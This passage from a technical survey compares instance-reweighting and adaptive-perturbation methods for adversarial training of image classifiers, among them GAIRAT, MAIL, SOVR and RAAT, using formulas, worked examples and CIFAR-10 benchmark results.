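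ARoW also emphasises vulnerable images, so this emphasis alone does not cause the failure. ARoW weights the loss on every clean image equally, and multiplies a TRADES-like penalty by 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class on the perturbed image. In the running example, that factor is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. ARoW had 87.65% clean accuracy and 55.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES.

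Given these results, GAIRAT's robustness no longer supports the conjecture about the trade-off. The conjecture may still be true, because the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured also supports it and does not depend on any training method.

### The response of GAIRAT's authors

Neither the GAIRAT paper nor its code page responds directly to Hitaj and colleagues, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede in the paper's conclusion that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks. They cite Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on GAIRAT. In the appendix, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that the accuracy of their ResNet-18 models drops to around 40% under the CW attack, which targets the logit margin. They attribute the uneven performance to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and argue that training with one attack cannot be expected to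 protect against every other.

The GAIRAT code page includes an invitation to attack the method's strongest model, which has 59.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This result does not establish whether the reweighting itself improves robustness, because training also used 500,000 additional images and a different loss that includes CW examples.

The mismatch between training and test attacks cannot alone explain GAIRAT's weakness under CW. PGD-AT also trains only on PGD examples, yet in experiments by Chen and colleagues its accuracy was 53.66% under both PGD and CW, while GAIRAT's fell from 56.69% under PGD to 44.63% under CW. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, which shares two authors with GAIRAT, reports that GAIRAT's accuracy under CW still dropped when it was trained on CW examples.

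### Milder weights

The same paper found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images weights below 0.2. It also found that the fifth of images most vulnerable to PGD and the fifth most vulnerable to CW were mostly different images. A weight near zero may therefore discard an image that another attack could easily cause the model to misclassify. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* likewise suggests that earlier weighting schemes fail against strong attacks because they reduce the influence of less vulnerable images too much.

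*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* replaced GAIRAT's step-count weight with a milder one, $2\sqrt{1-p_y(\tilde x)}$, where $p_y(\tilde x)$ is the true class's probability on the perturbed image. Before normalisation, an image with a probability of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.55, about 2.4 times the 0.63 given to an image with a probability of 0.9. In GAIRAT, an image with κ = 3 counts over 20,000 times as much as one with κ = 10. A ResNet-18 trained with these milder weights on PGD examples alone reached 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, 15 points above GAIRAT.

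The full method, LRAT, trains on both PGD and CW examples and sets a minimum total weight for each image, so that none drops out of training. Adding the minimum raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.80% to 48.60%. LRAT avoided GAIRAT's loss of robustness but brought no real gain over PGD-AT, which reached 48.57% without weights.

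## MAIL and SOVR: weighting by margin, and why weighting can backfire

GAIRAT may have failed because its step count is a poor measure of how close an image lies to the decision boundary, or because weighting the loss is the wrong way to protect images near it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, blamed the step count. Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), sets each image's weight by the gap between two predicted probabilities. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, traced the weakness of both GAIRAT and MAIL to the weighted loss. Their alternative, SOVR, gives hard images a different loss function instead of a larger weight.

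### What goes wrong with step counts

With a ten-step attack, GAIRAT's count can take only 11 values. Images with the highest count get almost no weight. Most of them are safe, but Wang, Liu and colleagues found that some are vulnerable.

The count also depends on the path the attack takes. In one test, PGD ran for 50 steps on a single image. The loss stopped rising after about 14 steps and the prediction never changed, so the image received the highest possible count. A version of PGD with momentum and a variable step size followed a very similar path but flipped the prediction at about the 15th step. GAIRAT would have treated this image as safe because its attack failed to flip the prediction.

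### MAIL's probability margins and weights

MAIL measures closeness to the boundary with a probability margin, the true class's probability minus that of the strongest other class. Wang, Liu and colleagues defined three versions:

$$\mathrm{PM}^{\text{nat}}=p_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x),\qquad \mathrm{PM}^{\text{adv}}=p_y(\tilde x)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\tilde x),\qquad \mathrm{PM}^{\text{dif}}=p_y(x)-p_y(\tilde x^{(\kappa)})$$

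The first uses the clean image and the second the perturbed one. The third is the fall in the true class's probability up to step κ, where the prediction flips. The running example has clean probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and perturbed ones of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the first two values are 0.5 and −0.1, and the third is 0.3 if the prediction flips only at the final step.

These margins vary continuously. The first two depend only on the image at which the model computes them, not on the path the attack took, while the third still needs the step count. MAIL still depends on how well the attack works, because if PGD gets stuck, the perturbed image keeps a large margin and MAIL also treats it as safe. Wang, Liu and colleagues used PM<sup>adv</sup> in their main experiments.

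A sigmoid function turns the margin into a weight:

$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big)}$$

The slope γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and the offset β is the margin at which the weight is one half. (This β is unrelated to the β of TRADES.) With a slope of 10 and an offset of 0, the running example gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. A safe image with a margin of 0.6 gets 1/(1 + e⁶) = 0.002. MAIL then divides the weights by their average in the batch, so only their ratios matter.

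The settings in the experiments give quite different ratios. The table adds an image that the model gets badly wrong under attack, with a margin of −0.9.

| Slope and offset | Margin −0.9 | Margin −0.1 | Margin 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
| 10 and −0.5 (MAIL with PGD-AT) | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.00002 |
| 2 and 0 (MAIL with TRADES) | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

With the PGD-AT setting, the badly misclassified image counts 55 times as much as the running example, which lies close to the boundary. Training therefore concentrates on the model's worst errors. Mislabelled images are often among them, and Wang, Liu and colleagues warned that MAIL may fit label noise more than ordinary adversarial training does. The TRADES setting is much milder and applies the weights only to the KL penalty, leaving the loss on clean images unweighted.

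As in GAIRAT, all weights stay at 1 during a burn-in period, here the first 74 epochs. In tests with TRADES, replacing the sigmoid with a function that sets some weights to zero lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.60% to 43.40%. A function with only two levels, both nonzero, reached 50.30%, so keeping every image in training mattered far more than the function's exact shape.

### MAIL's results by attack

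Wang, Liu and colleagues trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results. The PGD attack had 100 steps.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL with PGD-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
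| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | PGD-AT | 87.80% | 49.43% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | MAIL with PGD-AT | 84.83% | 58.86% | 51.26% | 47.10% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | TRADES | 86.36% | 54.88% | 56.18% | 53.40% |
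| WideResNet-32-10 | MAIL with TRADES | 84.00% | 57.40% | 56.20% | 53.90% |

MAIL's weights raised the accuracy of PGD-AT by six to nine points under PGD but lowered it by about one point under AutoAttack. On SVHN, the gain under PGD was almost 11 points and the loss under AutoAttack was more than five. The new measure recovered most of the robustness that GAIRAT had lost on CIFAR-10, but a model trained without weights was still more robust.

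Adding MAIL to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points on the small network and half a point on the wide one, but lowered clean accuracy by more than two points on both. Raising β in TRADES has a similar effect, so these results do not show a better trade-off.

In later tests by Kanai and colleagues on a ResNet-18, MAIL reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for PGD-AT. They list an offset of 0.5 where the original paper has −0.5, so their weights may differ from the original ones. But the original comparison also favoured MAIL, because its PGD-AT baseline of 44.90% is about three points lower than PGD-AT reaches in other papers.

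### How weighting shrinks logit margins

To find out why weighted methods fail, Kanai and colleagues computed the logit margin of every perturbed CIFAR-10 training image at the end of training and plotted histograms. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

The histogram for PGD-AT had two peaks. One consisted of easy images with large margins, and the other of hard images with margins near zero. GAIRAT, MAIL and MART each had a single, sharper peak near zero. The weights had not moved the hard images away from the boundary. Instead, the easy images had moved towards it. The averages for a ResNet-18 show the size of the effect:

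| Method | Average logit margin, perturbed training images | AutoAttack, test images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 3.66 | 48.0% |
| MART | 3.46 | 46.9% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 39.6% |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 49.4% |

Images with small margins are vulnerable because an attack can close the margin. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can change any logit by more than 1.5. An attacker can then narrow the gap between two logits by at most 3, so an image with a clean logit margin of 4 is safe, while one with a margin of 0.3 may not be.

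A large margin alone is not enough for robustness, since scaling up all the logits enlarges every margin without changing any decision. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared each margin with the gradients of the logits, which indicate how quickly an attack could close it. They counted the images whose margins were too small relative to these gradients. Methods with a larger share of such images generally had lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The count is an estimate, because the gradient at one point does not bound how much the logits can change across the whole box of allowed perturbations.

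Small cross-entropy gradients also help to explain the high scores under PGD. GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest of the methods tested, although the gradients of their individual logits were larger. An attack on the cross-entropy therefore made little progress against these models, even though their decisions were easy to change. This fits the finding that scaling the logits reveals GAIRAT's vulnerability.

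The diagnosis is most convincing for CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the PGD-AT histogram had two peaks halfway through training but only one at the end. MART also had a larger average margin than SOVR on SVHN, even though SOVR was the most robust method in the table under AutoAttack.

### SOVR: a different loss for hard images

Switching one-vs-the-rest loss, or SOVR, is based on an older loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

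$$\ell_{\text{OVR}}=-z_y+\sum_k\ln\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The loss is small only if the true class has a high logit and every other class has a low one. It is never smaller than the cross-entropy and, unlike the cross-entropy, it changes when the same number is added to every logit, so the running example needs specific logit values. If the logits sum to zero, those of the perturbed image are (0.39, 0.61, −1.00). The one-vs-the-rest loss is then 1.88, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.916.

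The main advantage of the one-vs-the-rest loss comes later, once the model classifies the image correctly. Suppose training has raised the true class's logit to 3 and lowered the other two to −3. The combined gradient pushing the true logit and a rival apart is now only 0.007 for the cross-entropy but 0.095 for the one-vs-the-rest loss, which therefore keeps widening the margin long after the cross-entropy has almost stopped.

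Kanai and colleagues proved a precise version of this. They considered a single image with $K$ classes whose logits start at zero and follow the gradient freely. After a long training time $t$, the logit margins are approximately

$$m_{\text{OVR}}\approx 2\ln(w_1t),\qquad m_{\text{CE}}\approx\ln(Kw_2t)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on the two losses. The ratio between the margins approaches 2, whatever the weights. A weight on the cross-entropy sits inside the logarithm, so multiplying it by 100 adds only ln 100 = 4.6 to the margin.

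The ratio approaches its limit slowly, though. With ten classes, both weights set to 1, and $t$ = 1,000, the margins are 13.8 and 9.2, a ratio of 1.5. Raising the cross-entropy weight to 100 would make them equal at the same $t$. The theorem also assumes that training can move one image's logits without affecting any other image, but a real network shares its parameters across images. Even so, when Kanai and colleagues trained networks entirely with one loss or the other, the final ratio was between 1.56 and 1.87.

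Using the one-vs-the-rest loss for every image caused overfitting. The margins on training images kept growing, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. SOVR therefore applies it only where it is most useful. In each batch, it ranks the perturbed images by logit margin and switches the $M$% with the smallest margins to the one-vs-the-rest loss, multiplied by a constant λ. The others keep the cross-entropy at full weight:

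$$\mathcal L_{\text{SOVR}}=\frac1n\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{easy}}\ell_{\text{CE}}(\tilde x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hard}}\ell_{\text{OVR}}(\tilde x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best settings were $M$ = 40 and λ = 0.4. If the running example is among the hard images, its loss is 0.4 × 1.88 = 0.75, which is less than its cross-entropy of 0.916, so SOVR does not simply make hard images count more. The ranking adds almost no computation because the attack is the same as in PGD-AT.

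The following table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. TSOVR is a version of TRADES that uses the SOVR loss on clean images.

| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.6% / 48.0% | 81.9% / 49.4% | 82.5% / 48.8% | 81.4% / 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.6% / 51.9% | 85.0% / 53.1% | 84.2% / 52.9% | 83.1% / 53.3% |
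| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.8% / 45.6% | 90.0% / 48.5% | 88.7% / 49.4% | 88.5% / 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.0% / 23.7% | 52.1% / 24.3% | 53.8% / 23.2% | 51.6% / 24.6% |

SOVR was more robust than PGD-AT in all four cases, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and its clean accuracy stayed within a point of PGD-AT's. It was not consistently more robust than TRADES. TSOVR was the most robust throughout but had the lowest clean accuracy.

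SOVR shows the opposite pattern to GAIRAT across attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, SOVR did worse than PGD-AT under 100-step PGD (50.9% against 52.5%) but better under CW (51.5% against 50.0%). GAIRAT had 62.0% under PGD and 40.0% under CW. Ranking the three methods by PGD is misleading here because it reverses their order under CW.

SOVR also stayed ahead when the attack budget was larger than the one used in training. At 12/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.3% for SOVR, 28.6% for PGD-AT and 20.2% for MAIL. With a million generated training images and the usual budget, SOVR's robust accuracy was 60.9% and PGD-AT's was 59.3%, though SOVR's clean accuracy was 0.4 points lower. These improvements are modest. Kanai and colleagues also tuned $M$ and λ for each dataset, which gave SOVR some advantage over methods run with their published settings.

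### Other ways to set the weights

Four other methods keep the weighted loss but choose the weights differently. LRAT, from *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, divides weight among several versions of the same image instead of moving it from one image to another. If $\tilde x_{ij}$ is the version of image $i$ produced by attack $j$, the loss for that image is

$$\Big[C-\sum_j\omega_{ij}\Big]_+\ell(x_i,y_i)+\sum_j\omega_{ij}\,\ell(\tilde x_{ij},y_i)$$

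The bracket, which counts as zero when it is negative, enforces the minimum total weight $C$, set to 0.1 in the experiments. LRAT trains on two attacks, PGD and CW. On two networks, it was almost two points more accurate than PGD-AT under PGD and about one point more accurate under CW.

VIR, from *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combines the model's confidence on the clean image with the effect of the attack:

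$$\omega=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)+\beta$$

With the settings for PGD-AT (α = 7, γ = 10, β = 0.007), the running example gets a weight of 0.0083, just above the minimum of 0.007. If its clean probability for the true class were 0.1 and the divergence stayed the same, the weight would be 0.54. VIR thus emphasises images that the model already gets wrong without an attack. Using the confidence factor alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%, while the full formula raised it slightly.

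VIR gained more with TRADES, but its penalty was also stronger than the baseline's. The minimum weight is 1.6 and the penalty's coefficient is 5, so every image's KL term is multiplied by at least 8, compared with 4 in the ResNet-18 baseline. The stronger penalty may explain some of the gain in robustness and the loss of 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

BiLAW replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, give this network the differences between the true class's probability and that of every class, and it returns a weight. They set aside 1,000 training images for validation and repeat three steps:

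1. They make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. They measure the robust loss of the trial classifier on the validation images and adjust the weighting network to lower it.
3. They return to the original classifier and update it with the new weights.

The adjustment raises the weight of a training image if its gradient points in a similar direction to the average gradient on the validation images. This is a form of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another.

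DONE takes its weights from the loss itself. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, look for a model that withstands both the worst perturbations and the worst weighting of the training images. A penalty keeps that weighting close to uniform, and the solution has a simple form:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/r}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the perturbed image. As $r$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the image with the highest loss, and a very large $r$ makes the weights equal. With $r$ = 1 and the cross-entropy, the weight is proportional to 1 divided by the probability the model gives the true class. The running example, with a probability of 0.4, then counts 1.9 times as much as an image with a probability of 0.75.

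The table compares each method with its unweighted baseline on CIFAR-10, as reported in its own paper.

| Method | Clean accuracy, baseline | Clean accuracy, weighted | AutoAttack, baseline | AutoAttack, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRAT with PGD-AT | 82.88% | 82.80% | 48.57% | 48.60% |
| VIR with PGD-AT | 84.12% | 84.59% | 47.92% | 48.21% |
| VIR with TRADES | 83.56% | 82.03% | 48.32% | 51.03% |
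| BiLAW with PGD-AT | 85.9% | 87.4% | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 83.1% | 87.1% | 52.1% | 53.6% |
| DONE with PGD-AT | 82.1% | 82.91% | 45.22% | 45.58% |

BiLAW is the only one of the four with large reported gains in clean accuracy and no loss of robustness. But Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the robust gain with TRADES could be due to chance. They also report 52.0% for MAIL on the same wide network, which is five points higher than the figure in MAIL's own paper. The four-point gain in clean accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance and is worth replicating on the full test set.

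LRAT, VIR and DONE each changed PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. EWAT, a simpler scheme, adds a weight based on the uncertainty of the prediction to a basic weight of 1. In the tests by Kanai and colleagues, it reached 48.2%, compared with 48.0% for PGD-AT. These methods avoid GAIRAT's large loss, but their weights add very little robustness.

### Effects on the weakest classes

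Average accuracy hides large differences between classes, and adversarial training widens them. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* cites an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which an ordinary network classified about 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. An adversarially trained network of the same type classified about 17% of cats and 59% of ships correctly under PGD attack.

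Weighting individual images also makes some classes count more than others in training, even though the formulas above do not set weights by class. VIR gave cats the largest total weight and cars the smallest. BiLAW likewise learned more large weights for birds, cats and other animals, and more small ones for ships and cars.

Sow and colleagues measured the effect on the three CIFAR-10 classes with the lowest robust accuracy. Under 20-step PGD, average accuracy on these classes was 28.35% with PGD-AT and 40.13% with DONE. They also trained on an unbalanced version of the dataset, in which some classes had far fewer images than others. On that version, accuracy on the weakest classes rose from 6.25% to 17.19%, while overall accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only half a point.

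Sow and colleagues tested the weakest classes only with PGD, so it is uncertain how much of this protection is real. Under PGD, GAIRAT reached 37.45% on those classes in the balanced dataset, but its overall accuracy under AutoAttack was four points below PGD-AT's. AutoAttack results for each class would show how much of the protection is real.

Wang, Liu and colleagues raised a different concern about fairness. A model trained with unequal weights should best protect test images that resemble the heavily weighted training images, and may protect others less. They thought this unfairness seemed inevitable in any reweighting method. The logit margins measured by Kanai and colleagues suggest that the loss of protection can be substantial, since GAIRAT and MAIL left even the easy images close to the decision boundary.

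## RAAT: weaker perturbations for examples near the decision boundary

GAIRAT and MAIL give images near the decision boundary more weight in training. Another group of methods trains on these images with smaller perturbations instead. In the general loss, every instance weight stays at 1, and only the maximum perturbation size varies between images. The motivation is a suspicion that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images, and that training on them at full strength lowers clean accuracy. Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) is a recent example, and three earlier methods also adapted the perturbation to the image.

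### A separate budget for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that a model cannot always be both accurate and robust within a fixed perturbation budget. In their example, the box of allowed perturbations around a training image of a bird also contains possible images of deer. A model that labels the whole box "bird" would misclassify those deer.

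IAAT keeps a separate budget for each image and updates it every epoch. It first attacks the image with slightly more than the previous budget. If the model still predicts the right class, the larger budget becomes the proposal. Otherwise IAAT attacks with the previous budget, and the proposal is a smaller budget if that attack also succeeds. The stored budget then moves part of the way to the proposal. Suppose an image has a budget of 6, the search step is 1 and the smoothing constant is 0.1. If attacks with budgets of 7 and 6 both succeed, the proposal is 5 and the new budget is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9.

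IAAT gives all images the same perturbation budget for about the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, because an untrained model's random predictions would shrink every budget. After that, it trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. The table shows robust accuracy under 1,000-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, PGD-AT | Clean, IAAT | Robust, PGD-AT | Robust, IAAT |
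|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rose by four to nine points. Robust accuracy rose by 1.7 points for the wide network on CIFAR-10 and fell by one to three points in the other three cases. A smaller budget for every image would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained PGD-AT with each budget from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these models. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points of clean accuracy, but its accuracy under targeted attacks at 16/255, the budget used to train the baseline, fell from 35.82% to 22.72%.

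These tests relied on PGD, and one result suggests treating them with caution. On CIFAR-10, the wide IAAT network did better than PGD-AT when PGD attacked it directly, but worse (58.20% against 62.77%) on perturbations computed for a separately trained copy. The argument about overlapping classes is also doubtful for CIFAR-10, because Yang and colleagues found its classes much further apart than twice the perturbation budget. Images outside the dataset may include closer pairs, but these are probably rare.

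### MMA: perturbing an image only as far as the boundary

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, sets the perturbation by the image's distance from the decision boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call this distance the margin, but it is a distance between inputs, unlike the logit and probability margins that SOVR and MAIL use. If $\delta_i^*$ is the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for image $i$, and $d_i$ is its size, the core of the loss is

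$$\mathcal L_{\text{MMA}}=\sum_{\substack{i\,\in\,\text{correct}\\ d_i<d_{\max}}}\ell(x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i)+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{misclassified}}\ell(x_j,y_j)$$

MMA estimates $\delta_i^*$ by running PGD to get a direction and then searching along it for the point where the prediction flips. With $d_{\max}$ = 32/255, an image 3/255 from the boundary gets a perturbation of 3/255, and one 12/255 away gets 12/255. PGD-AT would allow 8/255 for both. Ding and colleagues also added the ordinary loss on clean images, with half the weight of the MMA loss. Without this term, the loss became so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

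They proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, moves the boundary away from the image. Training with a fixed budget doesn't guarantee this for images whose distance to the boundary is smaller than the budget. For example, if the boundary is 3/255 from an image, training can lower the loss at 8/255 while the boundary moves closer. Measurements of Euclidean distance on 500 training images were consistent with this. After training with a fixed budget, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA. The smaller perturbations in MMA therefore help protect images near the boundary.

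PGD-AT had 85.14% clean accuracy and 46.47% robust accuracy at 8/255. MMA had 88.59% clean and 43.42% robust accuracy with $d_{\max}$ = 12/255, and 84.36% clean and 47.18% robust accuracy with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255. At 16/255, the second MMA model was more robust than PGD-AT (18.91% against 12.33%).

The MMA model's small lead at 8/255 disappeared under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at 41.44%, below the 44.04% of the PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues, which also had higher clean accuracy. Under adaptive PGD, the MMA model's robust accuracy was 50.12% with the cross-entropy loss but only 41.74% with the DLR loss.

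### Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack early

FAT, which the GAIRAT experiments included, keeps the full budget but stops the attack soon after it succeeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, changed the inner problem of the min-max loss. Among the perturbed versions that the model misclassifies by at least a small amount ρ, FAT looks for the one with the lowest loss:

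$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(x',y)-\min_k \ell(x',k)\ge\rho$$

If the model classifies every perturbed version correctly, FAT uses the one with the highest loss, as PGD-AT does. In practice, FAT runs PGD and stops τ steps after the prediction flips. In the running example, full PGD ends at (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) with a loss of 0.916. If class 2 first overtakes class 1 at (0.44, 0.46, 0.10), FAT with τ = 0 stops there, with a loss of 0.821.

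The attack stops early because a full attack can carry an image deep into the region of another class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues plotted the values in a late layer of a small network. Perturbed images from two classes were heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, but mostly separate when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. Early stopping also saves computation, particularly at the start of training, when a few steps are enough to cause a misclassification.

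Raising τ lowered clean accuracy steadily, while robust accuracy stopped improving at about τ = 2. On a wide network, FAT had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with published figures of 87.30% and 45.80% for PGD-AT. Combining FAT with TRADES at β = 6 raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.61% to 55.98%. However, in the GAIRAT experiments, FAT's accuracy under the longer PGD+ attack was five points lower than PGD-AT's, so FAT achieved part of its gain in clean accuracy by losing robustness.

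### The boundary experiment

These methods change the perturbations for many images at once, which makes it hard to tell which images matter. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the perturbations for one group at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 100 epochs, using misclassified images only in their clean form, as MMA does. They then divided the correctly classified images into boundary examples, whose predictions flipped under an attack with one tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255), and non-boundary examples, whose predictions did not.

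In separate training runs, Wang, Ye and colleagues reduced the perturbations for either boundary or non-boundary examples to 0.8/255 or zero and left the other group at full strength. For boundary examples, neither change had much effect on robustness, and the 0.8/255 perturbation improved clean accuracy. For non-boundary examples, weaker perturbations severely lowered robustness. They concluded that changing the weights or perturbations of boundary examples does little for robustness, which contradicts GAIRAT's reasoning for giving those examples more weight.

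### The RAAT loss

RAAT puts this result to use and adds a penalty called DICAR. The penalty uses two randomly cropped or flipped views of the same image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, and their perturbed versions, $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$. It blends the perturbed views pixel by pixel and asks the model's prediction for the blend to match the same blend of the two clean predictions. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RAAT}}=-\ln p_y(\tilde x)+\lambda\,\mathbb 1[\text{clean image correct}]\;\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(s\dot x'+(1-s)\ddot x'\big)\,\Big\|\,s\,p(\dot x)+(1-s)\,p(\ddot x)\Big)$$

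The share $s$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and λ defaults to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. The training input $\tilde x$ is the result of the weak attack if that attack causes a misclassification, and of the full attack otherwise.

Suppose the clean probabilities for a boundary example are (0.47, 0.43, 0.10). The weak attack changes them to (0.43, 0.47, 0.10) and the full attack to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). PGD-AT would train on the fully attacked image, with a loss of 1.609, while RAAT trains on the weakly attacked one, with a loss of 0.844. The weakly attacked image still moves the boundary in the right direction, but much less.

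The penalty is small by comparison. If the clean predictions for two views are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), an equal blend gives a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the model predicts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for the blended perturbed views, the midpoint between target and prediction is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the divergence is 0.023.

RAAT's loss gives the weak perturbation to boundary examples and to almost all images that the model misclassifies when clean, because those images almost always stay misclassified under the weak attack. The DICAR term still uses full-strength perturbations for every correctly classified image, including boundary examples. RAAT's overall results therefore do not isolate the effect of the boundary rule.

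RAAT combines the boundary rule with DICAR, and the appendix to *Robust Alignment* tests the two separately on CIFAR-10. Each improved both clean and robust accuracy. A suitable threshold for boundary examples also improved both accuracies, but Wang, Ye and colleagues kept it at one tenth of the budget in all their main experiments and suggested tuning it for other datasets. Values of λ between 1 and 3 worked best, compared with about 6 to 8 for TRADES and MART.

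A variant, RAAT++, replaces the cross-entropy with MART's boosted cross-entropy and adds MART's weighted KL penalty. It was more robust than RAAT under PGD, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was several points lower.

The combined gain is modest. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT exceeded PGD-AT by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. An older method, Cons-AT, penalises differences between the predictions for two perturbed views and has no special rule for boundary examples. RAAT beat it by only 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points under AutoAttack, about as much as results vary between runs.

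### Whether misalignment is the cause

Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a misalignment between inputs and the network's internal representations. They argue that fully perturbed boundary examples contain no pattern that the model can learn and apply to new images. Training on them anyway breaks the decision boundary into fragments. Some inputs then fall between the fragments, where they look like one class but have the representation of another.

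The boundary experiment measured only clean and robust accuracy, so it does not test this account directly. The same results could arise because the images are ambiguous, as Balaji and colleagues argued, because the full attack moves them too far into another class, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued, or because the network lacks the capacity to fit these images.

A simpler explanation for the finding about robustness is that the two groups differ in size. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a PGD-AT model fell from 85.14% to 67.73% as the budget rose from zero to 4/255. If it fell at a steady rate, an attack of 0.8/255 would flip the predictions for about 3.5% of the test images. The share among training images may differ, but boundary examples are probably a small minority, so weakening their perturbations should not change robustness much. Weakening the perturbations for almost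 all the other images removes most of the adversarial training.

A fairer comparison would weaken the perturbations for an equally large random sample of non-boundary examples. The MART experiment on misclassified images included such a control. However, group size cannot explain why the same few images affected clean accuracy, so the experiment still supports using weak perturbations on them.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) gives more direct evidence about representations by measuring how far PGD moved the logits of test images in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On average, the logits moved less when the attack changed the model's prediction than when it failed to. The opposite was true in a network trained on clean images and tested with random noise. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training over-learns hard examples by making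 the model insensitive to changes that it should use to place the boundary.

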